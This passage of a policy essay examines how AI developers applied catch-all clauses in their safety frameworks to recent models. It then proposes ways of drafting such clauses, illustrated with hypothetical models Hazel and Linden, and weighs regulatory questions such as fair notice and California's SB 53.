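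Voluntary restraint is also easy to reverse. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone the next day without breaking any rule or having to explain itself. Restricting a model may also hurt a company's business less than it seems to, since a powerful model that only selected customers can use attracts a lot of attention. The Mythos Preview case therefore shows that a developer will sometimes act on a danger outside its thresholds, but it is weak evidence of what a developer would do if acting badly hurt its business.

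In a later case, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The bar could be a written requirement that the model failed or a judgment that went beyond any requirement, so the case is hard to classify.

### The departures Anthropic admitted

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported where it had not followed the policy's exact terms. It listed the late round of tests, the missing safety buffer and two other departures.

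The first was that Anthropic had changed the tasks in a test of how well models could work on their own. The original tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic thought the new ones were a better measure of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. But on one reading of the policy, Anthropic should have updated the policy's text as well. This looks like a fairly harmless use of judgment, provided the new tasks were better.

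The other departure was potentially more serious. Some of Anthropic's tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model solves a dangerous task in 20% of independent attempts, it will usually fail a single attempt but has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8^10). A developer that allows only one attempt could therefore conclude that a model is below a threshold that a persistent user could get it to cross. Anthropic believed the risk of a large underestimate was low, and had recorded the problem in an internal report.

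Anthropic voluntarily published the list of departures, which few companies would do, and began systematically tracking gaps in its testing. But it judged the departures itself and saw a need for a more flexible policy. An outside reviewer might have concluded from the same list that the company needed more people to run its tests.

### Did judgment tighten the rules or loosen them?

These cases are easier to compare if the decision that a threshold applies is kept apart from the decision about what to do next.

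| Decision | Did the threshold apply? | What did the company do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, 2023–24 | Tests with missing techniques could have made models look safer | Looser than the text: late and incomplete tests |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stricter than the text: Anthropic acted because it could not rule the threshold out | Followed the text, after narrowing the security requirement |
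| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic resolved the doubt in favour of "no" | Stricter than the text: it wrote a sabotage report anyway |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No threshold covered the danger | Stricter than the text: it withheld the model from general release |
| Astra and biology, September 2026 | Stricter than the text: OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution | Kept the High safeguards in place |
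| Astra and cyberattacks, August–September 2026 | Stricter than the text: OpenAI acted before it was sure | Looser than the text, on the stricter reading: a partial pause instead of a halt |

Developers mostly used their judgment to tighten the rules when that meant an extra report, safeguards that already existed or a limited release. They loosened the rules when following them as written would have stopped the company's main work or delayed its tests. This pattern fits organisations that take the dangers seriously but have a lot to lose by falling behind. However, six decisions by two companies are far too few to establish the pattern, and the sample leaves out developers that publish less.

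The sample is also biased, because the public hears mainly about decisions that a company chooses to announce. Suppose a company makes ten close judgments in a year, resolves three cautiously and announces only those three. Outsiders would think it had been cautious every time. If OpenAI's leaders had decided not to track a new danger that staff had raised, they would have had no duty to tell anyone. The Opus 4.6 survey is a rare exception, in which a company published the details of a judgment that went in its own favour.

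Other pressures could also explain the caution. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra just after an embarrassing breach and five days after the EU gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. No one knows whether the cautious decisions were correct. Opus 4 may never have been dangerous enough to need ASL-3, or the safeguards may have prevented an attack that nobody heard about.

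The evidence of loosening is less vulnerable to this bias, because companies like to publicise their caution but have little reason to exaggerate their lapses. Anthropic's list of departures, its doubts about its own assessment and OpenAI's account of a pause that covered only part of its work all come from the companies themselves, and if anything probably understate the problem.

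## How can a catch-all be written so that it binds whoever applies it?

OpenAI could choose when to declare that Astra was at the Critical level, and Anthropic could choose which colleagues to question again about Opus 4.6, because their policies left those choices open. Better drafting can't remove the downsides of a decision, but it can settle in advance who decides, what evidence counts and what has to happen next.

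### The drafter's choices

How much discretion a catch-all leaves probably depends most on who makes the decision. If one person has the final say, as OpenAI's chief executive does on releases unless the board steps in, that person's interpretation mostly determines what the clause means.

A drafter can instead give several people separate power to start a process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does this for outside reviews. One condition for requiring a review is a decision that the public version of a risk report leaves out too much, and the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that decision. If each had an independent 30% chance of speaking up, at least one of them would speak up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4). If all four had to agree, the chance would be below 1%. Colleagues influence one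 another, so the real difference would be smaller.

Some trigger words make a duty depend on what the company chooses to conclude. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for reporting on a riskier internal model, for example, starts only when the company determines that the model is riskier, so the company can delay the deadline by delaying the determination. "Plausible" and "cannot rule out" require less certainty than "determines". Evaluators who see a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability would hardly determine that it does, but they would find it plausible and couldn't rule it out. Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" covers almost every capable model, so it suits a light duty such as further testing better than a ban on release.

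A drafter can also base the test on what an outsider would think. Anthropic, for example, defines an important omission as one that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important. A critic can then argue that the company's judgment was wrong, even if it was sincere.

Stated criteria narrow the range of answers that a decision-maker can defend. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that regulators define each risk level with a general description and several examples of what a model can do. A model would also belong in a level if it could perform an unlisted task "of equal complexity or safety consequence". The safety criterion is useful, but the complexity criterion would catch a model that was good at something difficult and harmless.

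Numbers can limit judgment without replacing it. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Risks between the two figures require judgment. Ayobami suggests a similar band for compute, in which regulators would decide case by case on models between 10^24 and 10^26 operations and always cover models above that range. Koessler and colleagues warn that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They think setting an acceptable level of risk beforehand helps prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, but may tempt companies to produce low estimates. They therefore want such figures to inform decisions, not settle them.

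The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. A company that may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous has little reason to investigate, because it can release the model while the danger is unknown. Requiring the company to show first that the model is safe enough delays release until it has evidence. This requirement partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will avoid looking for dangerous abilities, though somebody still has to judge whether the company has shown enough.

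The drafter should also state that the catch-all can only add duties. Otherwise a clause meant for unforeseen cases can be used to avoid existing ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how this happened to an exception in Anthropic's policy. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second covered a much more ordinary situation, letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

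The clause must also specify what happens once it is triggered. Ayobami objects to promises that a company "may pause development if necessary" and wants regulators to fix the response to each risk level in advance. The duties can grow with the evidence, starting with a test, then publication, with delay required only if the test goes badly. A company will more readily admit that a danger is plausible if doing so doesn't immediately stop its main project.

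A deadline limits how long the decision-maker can wait, provided it runs from an event other people can date, such as a test result or an employee's written warning. Written reasons make the decision easier to challenge, especially if the company must also explain why it decided not to apply the clause. Anthropic already does something similar internally by giving its board quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches of the policy, including those the company found unjustified.

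Outside reviewers can constrain a company only if they are independent and their opinion has consequences. Anthropic's rules on independence are fairly strict. Its reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead without the reviewers' agreement. In Britain, HMRC must at least wait for the tax panel's opinion before it acts.

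### One clause in four versions

Suppose a company's policy lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and then adds:

> We may take further measures if we judge other risks to be serious.

The company plans to release two models, Hazel and Linden, in four weeks. In an early test, Hazel persuades 30 of 100 simulated bank customers to withdraw their savings, and Linden persuades 12. The previous model persuaded 5. A better test would take two weeks. It would show that Hazel could help someone start a run on a major bank and that Linden is no more persuasive than the previous model, but nobody knows this yet.

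The original clause requires nothing of the company, so the company can release both models on time without running the better test or telling anyone about the early one.

The first improvement replaces the permission with a duty, a lower trigger and a criterion:

> If a test result or staff report makes it plausible that a model could cause a harm that is not on our list but is as severe as those on it, we must test for that harm before release. This clause cannot reduce any other duty.

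The company should now test both models, although its leaders still decide what is plausible. It finds that Hazel is dangerous and Linden isn't. It may still release Hazel, because the clause required only testing.

The second improvement adds a burden of proof, a deadline and published reasons:

> We must start the test within seven days of the result or report. We must not release the model without a written case, supported by evidence, that the risk is no greater than the risk we accept for listed harms. By the day of release, we must publish that case or our reasons for deciding this clause does not apply.

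If the company takes a week to start the test, two weeks to run it and a week to write up the results, Linden is still on time. Hazel is harder to release, because the company must explain why a model that can start a bank run is safe enough. But the company's leaders could argue that banks would stop the panic in time, and accept their own argument. They could then publish it on the day of release, so anyone could be using Hazel before a banking expert replied.

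The third improvement takes the final decision away from the company:

> An independent reviewer, whom our executives cannot choose or dismiss, must receive every such result and report. The reviewer decides whether this clause applies and whether our case is good enough, and must answer within 21 days of receiving the case. We may not release the model without the reviewer's approval.

The reviewer can now reject the argument about banks, and the company has to add safeguards or find better evidence. Linden may be three weeks late even though it was harmless.

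| Version | Hazel, which is dangerous | Linden, which is harmless | What would count as a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The company can release it untested | On time | Nothing |
| A duty to test | The company discovers the danger but may release it | On time | Skipping the test, if outsiders ever learn of the early result |
| A written case and published reasons | The company may release it if its own argument satisfies it | On time, if the work goes to plan | Starting late, or releasing it without a case or published reasons |
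| An outside decision | The company must satisfy the reviewer first | Up to three weeks late | Hiding a result, or releasing it without approval |

If the company gets four false alarms like Linden for every model like Hazel, the last version could delay harmless models by a total of 12 weeks for each dangerous one it holds back. That delay seems justified if it prevents a bank run, but not if the severity criterion is so loose that most of the dangers are minor. The company could reduce the delay by testing earlier or by letting the reviewer follow the tests as they happen.

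The last version has two other weaknesses. First, a reviewer can block a model by letting the 21-day deadline pass. Allowing release after 21 days would fix this, but an overworked reviewer might then let Hazel through by accident. Second, the company could rewrite the clause. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust, but the company may publish a change on the day it takes effect. The clause could say that any loosening applies only to models whose training starts afterwards. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and this rule would have prevented the narrower version from applying to that model. A company could still repeal the rule, but it would struggle to describe the repeal as a minor revision.

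### Fixed promises or published reasons?

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy but added measures meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Besides the regular Risk Reports, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other safety work. It calls these goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

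According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues partly that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company might have given a misleading picture of the risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports a second argument, from Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version. Karnofsky thinks companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly.

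Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the overall risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they prefer. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they complain that the company will be "grading its own homework".

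thezvi agrees that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". A voluntary promise has force mainly because people get angry when a company breaks it. A company that calls its promises goals gives them less to be angry about. thezvi also quotes critics who say that Anthropic had benefited from the impression that its promises were firm. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the company and its staff used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation.

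Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, accepts that many staff made the early commitments sound too firm. But Thomas thinks that committing to halt at a precise threshold led to misplaced priorities, and that outsiders should now ask whether the company's measures are any good. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, welcomes the public reports but worries about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

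Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, make a more general case against clauses interpreted by whoever wrote them. They sort the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, where a demand is something nobody can work around. They find that OpenAI requests some evaluations, demands none, and gives no priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 categories in a broad catalogue of AI risks. The gap is smaller than that count suggests, because the catalogue includes problems such as unequal performance across groups, which a policy on mass casualties was not meant to cover. The lack of demands follows partly from their definition, since a company can work around anything in a document that it enforces itself. But their argument is about this self-enforcement, which weakens precise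 promises as much as vague ones.

Anthropic's history gives some support to both sides. It built the ASL-3 safeguards that its old policy called for, but it dropped its commitment to much stronger security, meant to stop even state-backed hackers from stealing its models, before that commitment came due. Fixed promises may therefore work when a company can meet them with a burden it will accept, and fail when the burden is much greater.

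The best compromise is probably to fix the procedure in advance and leave the technical content flexible. Nobody knows which safeguards a model will need in 2028, but a company can already promise to investigate a warning within a week and share the results with someone outside the company. Williams and Freund suggest further promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

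### From principles to rules

A catch-all can also become more precise as people use it. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move from principles towards rules as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. They would decide how detailed to make each requirement separately. For example, regulators can already specify what information developers must report about their models, but a detailed rule on preventing misuse might soon be out of date.

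Schuett and colleagues also separate how specific a requirement should be from who should make it specific. A legislature might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, a regulator might say what evidence it expects, and a standards body might describe the tests. Whoever fills in the details should have the necessary knowledge, be able to update them quickly, and have incentives that match the public interest. AI companies usually meet the first two conditions but not the third, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices.

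After Hazel, for instance, a regulator could add the ability to start bank runs to the list of dangers, with a standard test and a threshold. The next developer would know the rule beforehand, and the reviewer would have more time for dangers nobody had seen before. A law could require the regulator to list the danger, or explain why not, within six months of each use of the catch-all.

More detailed rules aren't always better. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements, but these failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many people thought them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulators moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues note that they started out knowing more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators start out knowing less, so they have even more reason to see some cases before writing detailed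 rules.

### Is it fair to punish someone for breaking a vague clause?

Once a clause carries legal penalties, companies can object that they couldn't have known what it required, and courts sometimes agree. In 2012 the US Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against two television networks because the agency hadn't given them fair notice that brief nudity or isolated swear words could break its indecency rules. A vague AI clause could also discourage honest companies from building useful models.

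Schuett and colleagues reply that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and that they are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. This is a good answer for a clause that adds duties for companies already above a bright line, but a weaker one for a clause that also covers companies below it, because a small company with an unusually efficient model may have no legal department.

Regulators can help such a company by giving advance rulings. An American taxpayer can pay the Internal Revenue Service for a written answer about a planned transaction, and the agency will normally honour it if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. An AI developer could ask whether its model falls under a catch-all. But a developer looking for loopholes could ask about one design after another until it found one that the rule just failed to cover. The regulator can limit this by ruling only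 on real projects and by having each ruling lapse if later tests show that the model is more capable than the developer said. AI developers would also need answers within weeks, which a small agency may struggle to provide.

A safe harbour protects anyone who follows a specified procedure. EU law has a version of this, as Schuett and colleagues explain, in which a company is presumed to comply with its legal duties if it follows a technical standard from an officially appointed body. A safe harbour is itself a bright line, though, and companies might do only what it specifies. To reduce this problem, the law could protect a company from fines for its past conduct but still require it to act once someone discovers a danger.

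The third answer is to fine a company only if it ignores its duties after the regulator has told it that the catch-all applies to its model. This is fair, but it lets every company ignore the catch-all without penalty until it receives notice, and a developer that risks nothing else by doing so has little reason to comply sooner.

A legislature can recover much of the deterrent by treating the clear and vague parts of the clause differently. It could fine a company immediately for hiding a test result, missing a deadline or failing to keep records, since no honest company needs a ruling to know these are breaches. It could give notice first only on the harder question of whether a risk was severe enough. The company behind Hazel would then face a fine for concealing the early test, but not for sincerely misjudging how banks would respond.

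### When a company's own promises become law

The wording of a safety framework matters more once a law such as California's SB 53 makes the company follow it. A court can ask whether a company did what it said it "will" do, such as test a model, but it has nothing to enforce if the company wrote only that it "may" test. If the company must act only when it "determines" that a risk is serious, a prosecutor may have to prove that the company made that determination.

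This gives companies a reason to write more vaguely. Suppose a company can promise either to get an outside review before releasing any model that scores above 60 on a certain test, or to seek outside advice "where appropriate". If it estimates a 10% chance each year of breaking the first promise, and a breach would cost $1 million in fines and $20 million in legal fees and lost business, then under the law the precise wording costs it $2.1 million a year on average, while the vague wording costs almost nothing.

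A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of its legally enforceable document, as Anthropic and OpenAI can with their separate compliance documents. This may encourage candour, because the company can set a difficult goal without risking a fine for missing it. But people who read the ambitious policy may think it is legally enforceable too. Vague wording can also spread, since Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

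Legislators can specify a minimum that every framework must contain, such as who decides about unlisted dangers, how quickly, and who outside the company sees the result. They can also let an auditor reject a promise too vague to check. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a law could treat safety frameworks the same way.

A stronger measure is a default rule that applies wherever the company's framework has a gap or is unclear. For example, the law could require an outside review and a 60-day delay for any model with a plausible severe risk that the framework doesn't address. A company that wanted a faster procedure would have to write one, and a regulator would have to agree that it was specific enough to enforce.
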